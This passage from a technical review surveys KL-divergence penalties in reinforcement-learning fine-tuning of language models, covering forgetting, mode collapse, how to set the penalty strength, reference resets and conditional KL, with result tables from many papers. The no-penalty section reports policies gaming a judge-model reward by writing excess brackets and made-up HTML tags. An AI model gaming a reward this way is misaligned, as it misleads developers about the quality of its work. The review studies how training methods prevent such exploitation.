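|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference proportions kept | 0.825 | 0.165 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| Policy gradient | 0.961 | 0.029 | 0.01 | 1.27 |
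| Supervised, nearly all labels A | 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| Supervised, nearly all labels B | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.01 | 3.55 |

On-policy training ends near the minimum, while the result of supervised training depends on who wrote the labels. Policy-gradient training still removes much of the variety among correct answers, so a model that forgets little can still suffer mode collapse.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards of 0 and 1. Each update moves the policy towards a filtered version of itself, and repeated updates lead to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(policy || reference). The proof assumes that the policies form an exponential family, which is generally false for neural networks. It also assumes that each update fits the filtered version almost exactly. Ordinary small gradient steps don't, which is why the policy gradient in the table misses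 the minimum.

To find out which feature of reinforcement learning helps a model retain general ability, the researchers trained four versions on the chemistry questions. Two used on-policy training, one with GRPO, which reinforces correct answers and makes wrong ones less likely, and the other with a simpler method that only reinforces correct answers. The other two used fixed data, one with wrong answers to make less likely and one without. Both on-policy versions retained more general ability and had smaller divergences than the fixed-data versions. Training against wrong answers made little difference.

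### Evidence from other language models

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle, then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. The table gives the gain on the trained task followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points, so a negative drop is an improvement. The supervised runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that lacks GRPO's comparison of responses within a group.

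| Model and task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

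These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it left the trade-off between task gains and losses in general ability about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The penalty was therefore not the main reason that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

Their explanation starts from the rule that reverse KL fits one mode and forward KL covers all of them, which would suggest that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting. They tested this with bell curves, using a target with an "old" peak for existing knowledge and a "new" peak for the task. When the policy was a single bell curve on the old peak, learning 90% of the new peak removed 0.64 of the overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the rule predicts.

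The result changed when the policy had two peaks, one near the old target and one some way from the new one. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new target and left the first almost intact, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old target. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like this two-peaked policy, because it already has many kinds of behaviour. When they moved the new target further away, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting.

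However, the simulation does not isolate the effect of the KL's direction. The forward-KL version learned only from samples of the new peak, so it could improve its fit by taking probability from the old one. It also failed to learn the new peak at the reverse-KL version's learning rate and needed one 15 times as high.

Training on the model's own correct answers gave a more puzzling result. These answers come from the initial model, so they follow the filtered model's distribution, as the oracle labels do. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 35 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Its forward KL was also far larger, at 39 against 4, so it had not converged to the filtered model. It had probably fitted the few stored answers for each prompt instead of the distribution they came from.

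Fresh samples avoid this problem. If a policy always solves a prompt, reinforcing its new samples has no effect on average, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero. Stored samples lose this property as soon as the policy changes. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training reached the same target-task score as training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Generating answers once per pass also takes less compute than sampling new ones at every step.

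Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit). GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting.

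Part of the weakness comes from pooling the tasks. The small Llama model lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown at a divergence of 71 nats, while a small Qwen model lost 14 points after supervised training on MMLU at a divergence of 3. A divergence that is safe on one task may therefore not be safe on another.

### Selective updates

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues say it attributes the reduced forgetting to negative examples, but the paper's 2026 version attributes it to selective updates. In GRPO, a prompt produces no reward signal if every response in the group gets the same reward. Training therefore doesn't update the model on prompts that it always solves or never solves, whereas supervised training moves the model towards the given answer every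 time.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven question-answering datasets in sequence. After the last one, accuracy had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with supervised training and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the original model scored 52.1%, the supervised model 40.1% and the GRPO model 54.2%.

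Their evidence for selective updates is less direct. Training on prompts that the model could not solve at first became unstable, but this is evidence about learning the new task, not keeping old ones. When they removed such prompts, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If these prompts had been the source of harmful updates, removing them should have reduced forgetting. The selective-update explanation also overlaps with on-policy sampling, since even REINFORCE doesn't change the model on average when it trains on prompts that the policy always solves.

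Removing the KL penalty (β = 0.01) lowered the final average on the seven trained tasks only slightly, from 60.0% to 59.5%. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises training. Runs without it needed several restarts from earlier checkpoints, and the reported results come from the attempts that converged. But on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the score when the model wrote out its reasoning was 88.5% with the penalty and 74.2% without it. The penalty may therefore have protected some general abilities that the seven-task average does not measure.

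### New prompts and old prompts

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies used tasks that were too familiar to the models. For example, Lai and colleagues' datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues built a sequence of five recent tasks with images: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

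They also point out that the usual penalty compares the two models on the wrong prompts. A policy could answer chemistry questions exactly as before and return an empty response to every programming question. A KL penalty on chemistry prompts would then be zero. To guarantee retention, the comparison has to use prompts from the old task:

|change in average old-task reward| ≤ B √(KL(old policy || new policy) / 2)

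Here B is the range of the reward, and the divergence is measured over whole responses and averaged over old-task prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, which long responses easily exceed, the limit is 100 points, the full range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound is compatible with the predictor Shenfeld and colleagues found. All tasks share the same weights, so a large change on new prompts often comes with changes on other prompts, though this is not guaranteed when the tasks differ. A penalty on new prompts can lower the divergence there without lowering it on old prompts, which would weaken this relationship.

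The table gives results for Qwen3-VL models, which also read images. "After each task" is the accuracy on each task just after training on it, averaged across tasks, and "at the end" is the average on the same tasks after all five stages. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

| Model | Training | After each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
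| 4B | Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| 4B | GRPO, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B | GRPO, KL on new prompts | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 4B | GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 4B | CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |
| 2B | Supervised | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| 2B | GRPO, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B | GRPO, KL on new prompts | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 2B | GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| 2B | CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 11.5 |

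Reinforcement learning caused forgetting, though less than supervised training did. In Luo and colleagues' results, the KL penalty cut forgetting by about 40% in both models, although they write that it fails to reduce forgetting. At 2B, the penalty reduced learning so much that final accuracy was still lower than without it. At 4B, it reduced learning only slightly and raised final accuracy by 3.7 points. Each method was tested at only one setting, so it is unclear whether a weaker penalty would have improved the tradeoff between learning and forgetting at 2B.

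CPO replaces the comparison on old prompts with a penalty on parameter changes, so it needs no stored data. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately a sum of squared parameter changes, each weighted by how much the parameter affects the old responses. CPO assumes that the parameters that changed most during an earlier task are the important ones and discourages further changes to them. Protecting these parameters gave a final accuracy of 67.3% at 4B, compared with 56.2% for protecting a random set of the same size.

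### Random text as a substitute for old prompts

Old-task prompts are hard to collect when the aim is to protect everything a model can do. DPH-RL's stored reference answers cover only the questions in its training set. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the prompts need to resemble the tasks being protected. They gave the frozen reference model 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens and stored its next-token predictions. During reinforcement learning on another task, they penalised the policy for departing from these predictions on the same sequences.

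The penalty compares the average embedding of the next token under the fine-tuned and reference models instead of using a KL divergence, so moving probability to a token with a similar embedding increases the penalty only slightly. It also gives more weight to positions where the reference model spreads probability over a few plausible tokens.

Qwen3-VL models of three sizes were trained on each of three tasks, then tested on ten other benchmarks. With random text, the worst loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1% of the original score in all nine combinations of size and task. An ordinary KL penalty on new-task prompts did well in some cases, with a worst loss of 7.8% in one, but the worst loss in another was 36%. On the medical task, this penalty reduced the worst loss of InternVL3.5-1B from 57% to 26% but increased that of Gemma 4 E2B from 13% to 53%.

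Random text also did better than a selected set of real images and questions, given enough of it. It was worse with 320 sequences and about equal with 640. The real set protected abilities it represented, such as reading text in images, but not others, such as understanding diagrams. Random text may do better because it exercises many parts of the network without favouring any one skill. However, it cannot show which changes the new task needs, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that abilities close to that task may require real examples.

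Most of these results come from single runs, although three seeds for one combination supported the same conclusions. On four text-only models, reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting to begin with. This may explain much of the disagreement with Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues, whose language models were also text-only.

### The alignment tax and pretraining data

Developers met the same problem when they first trained assistants with human feedback. They called the resulting loss on standard benchmarks the alignment tax. OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a remedy that mixes pretraining text into reinforcement learning. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, the objective has two separate controls:

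average reward − β KL(policy || reference) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The KL term acts only on responses to the training prompts. The γ term is ordinary supervised training on pretraining text, which covers many subjects that the prompts may leave out. Its purpose was to repair the drops in performance on public language benchmarks.

A larger KL penalty coefficient, β, is a simpler remedy, but it restrains the behaviour that the reward is meant to change. Even with pretraining text mixed in, InstructGPT's ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor at β = 2, so a penalty a hundred times stronger than the best one would have given up much of the gain from human feedback. Ratings were also poor at β = 0, so pretraining text did not replace the KL penalty.

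The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for γ. Too large a value impeded learning from the reward model, and too small a value did little to reduce the alignment tax. With β = 0.04 and one particular reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics.

### Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

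All these methods depend on whoever does the later training, and a developer who releases a safety-trained model cannot make others use a KL penalty when they adapt it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the earlier training stage. Its method, FRPO, looks for a policy whose reward stays high under the worst policy change within a fixed KL distance.

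If Q is the later policy and ρ the distance allowed, training maximises

the lowest average reward of any Q with KL(Q || policy) ≤ ρ

minus the usual penalty towards the reference model. The divergence is averaged over prompts from the first stage, so it concerns the behaviour that the developer wants to protect. The worst Q multiplies the policy's probability for each response by exp(−r/λ) and normalises. This is the formula for the target distribution with the sign of the reward reversed. For a fixed λ, the first part of the objective becomes, for each prompt,

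−λ log average(exp(−r/λ))

where the average runs over the policy's responses. A smaller λ prepares for larger changes. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, and another earns 1 in 80% of its responses and 0 in the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.80 and the second only 0.32, because a small shift could make the second policy's failures common.

To test how well models retain mathematical ability, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with either GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned each model on 25,000 programming examples. Both models solved 73.0% of the MATH500 problems before the programming stage. Afterwards, the GRPO model solved 42.3% and the FRPO model with λ = 2 solved 64.5%. Their programming scores were almost the same, at 62.5% and 62.4%. FRPO retained more mathematical ability than GRPO at all seven values of λ, though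 at λ = 10 the difference was only about two points.

The reward in this test was close to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With such a reward, the objective depends only on the policy's accuracy on each prompt, so all fully correct policies score the same. However, the objective changes how much each prompt counts. A small gain in accuracy on a prompt that the policy nearly always solves counts exp(1/λ) times as much as the same gain on one that it never solves, or 1.65 times at λ = 2. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more reliable answers to prompts that the policy could already solve.

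Mistral and Qwen models trained with FRPO also kept more of their safety training than those trained with GRPO when the researchers later fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. However, FRPO protected only the behaviour it rewarded. After the mathematics training, the Mistral model's programming score fell from 31.1% to 24.4% with FRPO and from 32.3% to 24.4% with GRPO.

The size of the KL ball, ρ, is less certain than it appears from the formula. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that most of their later fine-tuning runs moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and they used these values as ρ when choosing λ for the safety experiments. But ρ in the derivation is the divergence over a whole response, which would be 30 nats for 100 tokens at 0.3 nats per token. Their approximate rule, λ = (standard deviation of the reward) / √(2ρ), would then give 0.009 instead of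 0.09. A λ of 0.2 worked best in their experiments, so the method's success does not confirm that it protects against every policy that later training could reach.

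## How strong the penalty should be and which reference to use

The penalty strength β is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further away improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1. Few developers know in advance how many nats a task needs, so β is hard to set directly.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a developer can choose an accuracy instead and work out β from it, as Dymetman does. The target distribution multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), so

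β = 1 / log(desired odds / odds under the reference model)

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and the developer wants 95%. The odds of a correct answer must rise from 0.25 to 19, a factor of 76, which gives β = 1/log 76 ≈ 0.23. With the same β, accuracy rises to 99% on a problem that the reference model solves half the time, but to only 43% on one that it solves 1% of the time.

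At β = 0.05, the target would reach 99.8% accuracy even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. Lowering β further adds almost nothing to the target's accuracy, yet developers often use values such as 0.001, probably because real training moves the policy much further than correctness requires. For example, the penalty for the earlier policy at 25 nats is 2.5 points at β = 0.1 but only 0.025 points at β = 0.001.

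The formula also depends on the scale of the rewards. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer, so the same accuracies correspond to a β ten times as large. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so the gap between correct and wrong answers is 2 points when half the group is correct and 10 points when 99% is. A fixed β in the loss therefore has less effect as a problem gets easier. Dr. GRPO, a revision of the method, drops this division.

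β can also vary between responses. Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, subtract each response's advantage from a base value of 0.04. They limit the advantage to between −0.04 and 0.04, so β ranges from 0 to 0.08. Advantages in GRPO are usually much larger than 0.04, so in practice this rule works like a switch, with no penalty on above-average responses and a double penalty on the rest. It therefore does little to stop one good response from crowding out another. In their main image experiment, which used a different distance and a wider range, a diversity score was 5.13 after training, compared with 5.08 before training and 3.86 for an earlier method with a fixed penalty. The two methods also used the reward differently, so the variable penalty may not explain the whole difference.

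### Training without the penalty

DAPO and Dr. GRPO leave out the KL penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so do the recipes for the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, while Kimi K2 kept it for stability. The main argument for removing it is that an automatic check is as accurate far from the reference model as near it, so the policy can move as far as the task requires. Removing it also saves the memory and computing needed to run a second model on every response, and it did not destroy variety in the Olmo 3 models trained directly from the base model.

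The argument is weaker when the reward is less reliable. The same paper trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One used rules to check the answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. Its last column is for gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward instead of using a KL penalty.

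| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rules | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, rules | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, judge model | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, judge model | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With rewards from the judge model, the larger model trained without a penalty finished far below its starting score. Policies learned to earn high scores from the judge by writing excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. The researchers did not tune β for these runs, so a weaker penalty might have hurt the smaller model less.

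Even with a reliable check, a model can get worse at hard problems while it improves on easy ones. On the MATH dataset, a model trained without regularization improved from 11.7% to 15.2% on the hardest fifth of the questions in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly.

### Capable and weak starting models

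In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the conflicting reports about the penalty. They treat planning as finding a path through a network. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, each arrangement of blocks is a node and each legal move is a link. They first trained a small transformer on random paths in a 100-node network, then trained it by policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path.

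Without a penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the number of different correct paths kept falling until the model gave only one for each pair of start and goal. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as the paths became less varied. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but did not reach full training accuracy. A stronger penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy further.

In their theory, the penalised policy gives each next step a probability proportional to

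base model's probability × exp(chance that the path will be valid / β)

or else drops the step entirely. If the base model already takes valid steps fairly often, the penalty keeps several of them in use. If it rarely takes a valid step, the penalty also keeps that step rare. The accuracy formula shows the same pattern, since β = 0.23 brought one problem to 99% and left another at 43%.

This is a reason to use a weaker penalty on a weak model, but not necessarily to remove it. At β = 0.05, the exact optimum would use even very rare valid steps nearly all the time. Every run in the main experiments also started from the same base model, so they tested the effect of the penalty's strength but not of the model's initial ability.

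### Rewards for confidence

Preventing collapse with a penalty is harder when the reward itself favours a narrow distribution. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems without running the programs it wrote. They rewarded the model's own confidence, measured in four ways. The measures were self-certainty (the distance of the next-token distribution from a uniform one), low token entropy, a high average log-probability for the response, and a large gap between the two most likely tokens.

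The table compares training with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.005. Accuracy is the percentage of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved. Responses were about 7,300 tokens long at the start of training and could not exceed 8,192.

| Reward | KL penalty | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | No | 15.2 | 9.3 | 607 |
| Self-certainty | Yes | 15.0 | 13.0 | 1,460 |
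| Low token entropy | No | 16.6 | 13.9 | 8,100 |
| Low token entropy | Yes | 16.0 | 12.7 | 1,038 |
| Response log-probability | No | 15.1 | 13.9 | 8,000 |
| Response log-probability | Yes | 15.3 | 14.2 | 1,170 |
| Gap between top tokens | No | 15.0 | 13.3 | 8,180 |
| Gap between top tokens | Yes | 15.9 | 14.1 | 1,170 |

Final accuracy was higher with the penalty for three of the four rewards, but every penalised model still ended with very short responses and lower accuracy than at its peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that with the low-entropy reward, the penalty made responses collapse to short lengths instead of the maximum length, and that with the last two rewards, it prevented the collapse to maximum length.

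This conclusion is doubtful because the runs had different lengths. The self-certainty run lasted 200 steps without the penalty and 80 with it. By step 100, the responses of every unpenalised model had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens, and the 8,000-token responses appeared only later. If the other penalised runs also stopped early, their short responses may be an earlier stage of the same collapse. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the penalty prevents the collapse or only delays it.

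A model trained using GRPO with rewards from real test cases and no KL penalty kept most of its entropy and wrote about 5,300 tokens at step 100. So the main cause of the collapse was the confidence rewards rather than the missing penalty.

### Moving and reshaping the reference

A fixed reference model restricts the policy more as training goes on, because the policy's divergence from it grows while the reward levels off. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward.

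If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies the probability of a response by exp(reward/β) and normalises. After k stages, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the target for a fixed reference and a penalty of β/k. With exact training, resets therefore preserve the original proportions among equally rewarded responses, just as a fixed reference does. Real training can lose a correct method by chance, and a reset then makes the narrower policy the new reference. From then on, the penalty resists the return of the lost method.

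*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested whether a weaker penalty could replace resets. It trained summarisers against a learned reward model and judged them with a separate gold model. With resets every 200 steps, the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries rose from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B, from 69% to 76% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share stayed at about 82% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

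No fixed β matched the resets on Pythia 1B, even at the same divergence from the initial model. This differs from Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the gold score depended only on the divergence. A decaying penalty, equal to β/i in stage i with the original reference, did better than a fixed one but worse than the resets. Since the decaying penalty and the resets have the same optimum at each stage, the difference in results must come from the path training takes.

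The researchers attribute it to the policy reaching flatter regions of the reward. After each reset, the reward gradient first jumped in size, then shrank once the reward levelled off. The reward model's errors on the policy's responses fell at the same time. If true quality changes little between similar responses, a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error, so a policy in a flat region is less likely to be exploiting such an error.

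Gradient regularization pursues flat regions directly. It maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the reward gradient)²

where γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The change between the two gradients shows how to make the gradient smaller. In one set-up, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

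The next table compares the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. It gives the percentage of each method's responses that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to reference responses. GPT-4.1-Nano also labelled the reward model's training data.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before | No penalty | Fixed KL | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
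| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Here resets beat a fixed reference only for the smallest model. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model with two other reward models. Gradient regularization did better again with the weaker one, but resets did better with the most accurate one, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

The mathematical argument for flat regions assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not describe a language model. Favouring flat regions also does not protect against errors that are themselves flat, such as when a reward model gives every long answer about the same extra reward. The experiments compare quality and accuracy, so they do not show whether gradient regularization preserves variety.

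A developer can also change the reference model without moving it to the current policy. *SAGE* multiplies the reference probability of each response by a positive number q(y), which is held fixed during each update. Expanding the logarithm shows that this is the same as adding β log q(y) to the reward. *SAGE* builds q from signals such as token entropy, which tends to be high where a solution could continue in several ways, and reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 on three sets of mathematics problems.

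The case for SAGE rests partly on a theorem that ordinary KL-penalised training cannot make correct responses visible to users if they are too rare to appear in the training samples. The penalty's target can itself make a rare method visible. For example, filtering out errors raised one method's share from 1% to 6%.

### A teacher as the reference

The reference can also be a different model that is better at the task. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice, citing the 2026 reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Developers first train specialist models for different fields, using supervised training and then reinforcement learning. They then combine the specialists into one model through methods such as on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes responses and training minimises KL(policy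 || teacher), with the specialists as teachers. This amounts to training on the KL penalty with no task reward.

How noisy on-policy distillation is depends on how far the policy is from the teacher. It weights each sampled response in proportion to log(teacher's probability / policy's probability). If the two models are identical, these logarithms are all zero and training doesn't change the policy. Supervised training on the teacher's responses would still change the parameters at random, because its gradients cancel only on average. When the policy is far from the teacher, the logarithms can become very large, and on-policy distillation can be much noisier than supervised training.

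Huang and colleagues tested close and distant teachers with single runs. On-policy distillation beat supervised training by 0.6 to 1.0 points, averaged over three mathematics tests, when the teacher was the student model after 50, 100 or 200 steps of GRPO. With a much stronger teacher, the student Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.3% to 47.5% under supervised training but fell to 3.2% under on-policy distillation. Another student, starting at 53.6%, came close to the same teacher's 72.3% with either method. A distant reference can therefore work, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B probably needed supervised training before the on-policy stage.

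### How sampling noise narrows a policy

When a model learns from its own responses, randomness in the updates can also reduce variety, even if the average update is zero. This can happen when training samples responses from the current policy and makes each one more probable. Policy-gradient training does this when every response earns a reward of 1 and nothing is subtracted from the reward.

Suppose two correct answers, A and B, each start with probability 0.5. If the program draws A, the update raises A's softmax score relative to B's by 1 − p, where p is A's current probability. If it draws B, the update lowers A's relative score by p. After one update, the probabilities are either (0.62, 0.38) or (0.38, 0.62). A's probability is still 0.5 on average, but the entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.66 nats in both cases. From (0.62, 0.38), the next update lowers the entropy to 0.61 if the program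 draws A and raises it to 0.69 if it draws B, for an average of 0.64.

Huang and colleagues call this variance accumulation. They prove that such an update lowers the expected entropy if entropy, as a function of the weights, is concave (curves downwards) along every possible update. The expected entropy loss per update grows roughly with the square of the learning rate and is inversely proportional to the number of responses. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates should therefore roughly halve the total entropy loss.

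In the example with two answers, the concavity condition fails once either answer's probability exceeds about 82%. From (0.95, 0.05), the same kind of update raises the average entropy slightly, from 0.199 to 0.200 nats. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring KL(even distribution || policy) over the valid next steps. They prove that once the policy has stopped making errors, this divergence never falls on average, however narrow the policy already is. Their model kept losing paths after it reached full accuracy, which fits this result.

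Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a reward of −1 for every response. This makes common responses less likely, so most updates should raise the entropy. But the average update is still zero, and their theorem still predicts that entropy will decline. In the experiment, occasional large falls in entropy outweighed the more frequent rises. This is evidence that noise can narrow a policy even without the usual advantage for common responses that Sinha and colleagues analysed.

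GRPO and RLOO already remove some of this noise, because they leave the policy unchanged when every response in a group gets the same reward. But when a group has both correct and incorrect responses, training still reinforces whichever correct ones happened to be sampled. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, methods that compare responses slowed the loss of entropy while reaching similar training rewards. Sampling more responses per prompt should reduce the noise further.

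### Penalising only the spread among correct responses

A fall in entropy may only mean that the policy makes fewer errors. For a prompt with accuracy ρ, Huang and colleagues split the entropy exactly:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct responses) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong responses)

Here h(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), which is at most 0.69 nats. The other two entropies are those of the policy restricted to correct responses and to wrong responses. In their measurements, the entropy of wrong responses was usually several times that of correct ones.

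Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 50 nats and wrong ones 200. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and the distribution within each group stays the same, total entropy falls from about 156 to 81 nats, even though correct responses remain just as varied. This helps explain why earlier studies found that entropy falls almost linearly as accuracy rises, but it cannot explain the reported falls in pass@k at large k.

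An ordinary KL penalty charges the policy for becoming more accurate as well as for becoming narrower. Conditional KL charges only for changes among correct responses:

KL(policy's correct responses || filtered model)

In the earlier prompt with five responses, the filtered model has an ordinary KL of 0.69 nats from the reference model and a conditional KL of zero. A policy that always gives response 2 has an ordinary KL of 1.51 nats and a conditional KL of 0.82. Reward minus β times the conditional KL is therefore highest at the filtered model for every positive β. With an ordinary KL penalty, the optimum only approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero.

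A policy that cannot represent the filtered model may still collapse. Dymetman's broad policy is correct 93% of the time with a conditional KL of almost zero, while the narrow policy is correct 98% of the time with a conditional KL of 0.64 nats. Under the conditional KL penalty, the broad policy scores higher only when β is above 0.05/0.64 ≈ 0.078, which is slightly larger than the β of 0.064 needed under the ordinary penalty.

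Estimating the conditional KL might seem to require the total probability of all correct responses, which no program can compute for long texts. Huang and colleagues avoid this by comparing correct responses within a group:

1. For each correct response, compute d = log(policy's probability / reference probability) over the whole response.
2. Subtract the average d of the group's correct responses.
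3. Deduct β times the result from that response's reward.

Wrong responses receive no adjustment, and neither does the only correct response in a group. If three correct responses have d values of 3, 2 and 1, the first loses β points, the second is unchanged and the third gains β points. A general rise in accuracy adds the same amount to d for every correct response, so the subtraction removes it and leaves only how much each one has gained or lost relative to the others.

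If n of the G responses to a prompt are correct and n is at least 2, the penalty's expected gradient is (n − 1)/G times the gradient of the conditional KL. The penalty is therefore much weaker on hard prompts. With four responses per prompt, the average multiplier is 0.65 at an accuracy of 90% but only 0.014 at 10%. Rare solutions to hard problems get the least protection, although larger groups would help. The estimator also relies on the policy's own samples, so it cannot restore a method that the policy has stopped using.

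The rule is nearly the opposite of Fan and colleagues' rule, which relaxes the penalty on good responses and strengthens it on poor ones. Conditional KL suits tasks where variety among correct answers matters and the check is reliable. If the check accepts some wrong answers, the penalty preserves their share of the responses too. The penalty also does not limit how strange the rejected responses become.

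Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH using GRPO with four responses per prompt, and compared ordinary and conditional penalties. A conditional penalty with β = 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct responses as an ordinary one with β = 0.3, and it consistently reached higher accuracy. This advantage lasted through 20 passes over the training data. Strong ordinary penalties sharply limited the gain in reward.

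They then compared pass@k on MATH500 and two harder sets, Apex Shortlist and Apex 2025. The model trained without a penalty did better on problems similar to its training data but collapsed on harder ones, such as those in Apex 2025. Conditional KL gave better results than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. The two penalties differ in strength at the same β, so comparing them at equal entropy among correct responses is more informative, but that comparison covers only one pair of settings. These runs also used only one random seed and one small model.

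## Regularizing supervised and preference fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can remove variety from a model's responses, as it did in the Think line of Olmo 3, and a KL penalty added afterward does not restore it. Developers can address this earlier by changing the loss or the data used in supervised fine-tuning. Preference training with DPO has a different problem, which is that the KL penalty in its loss often fails to keep the policy close to the reference model.

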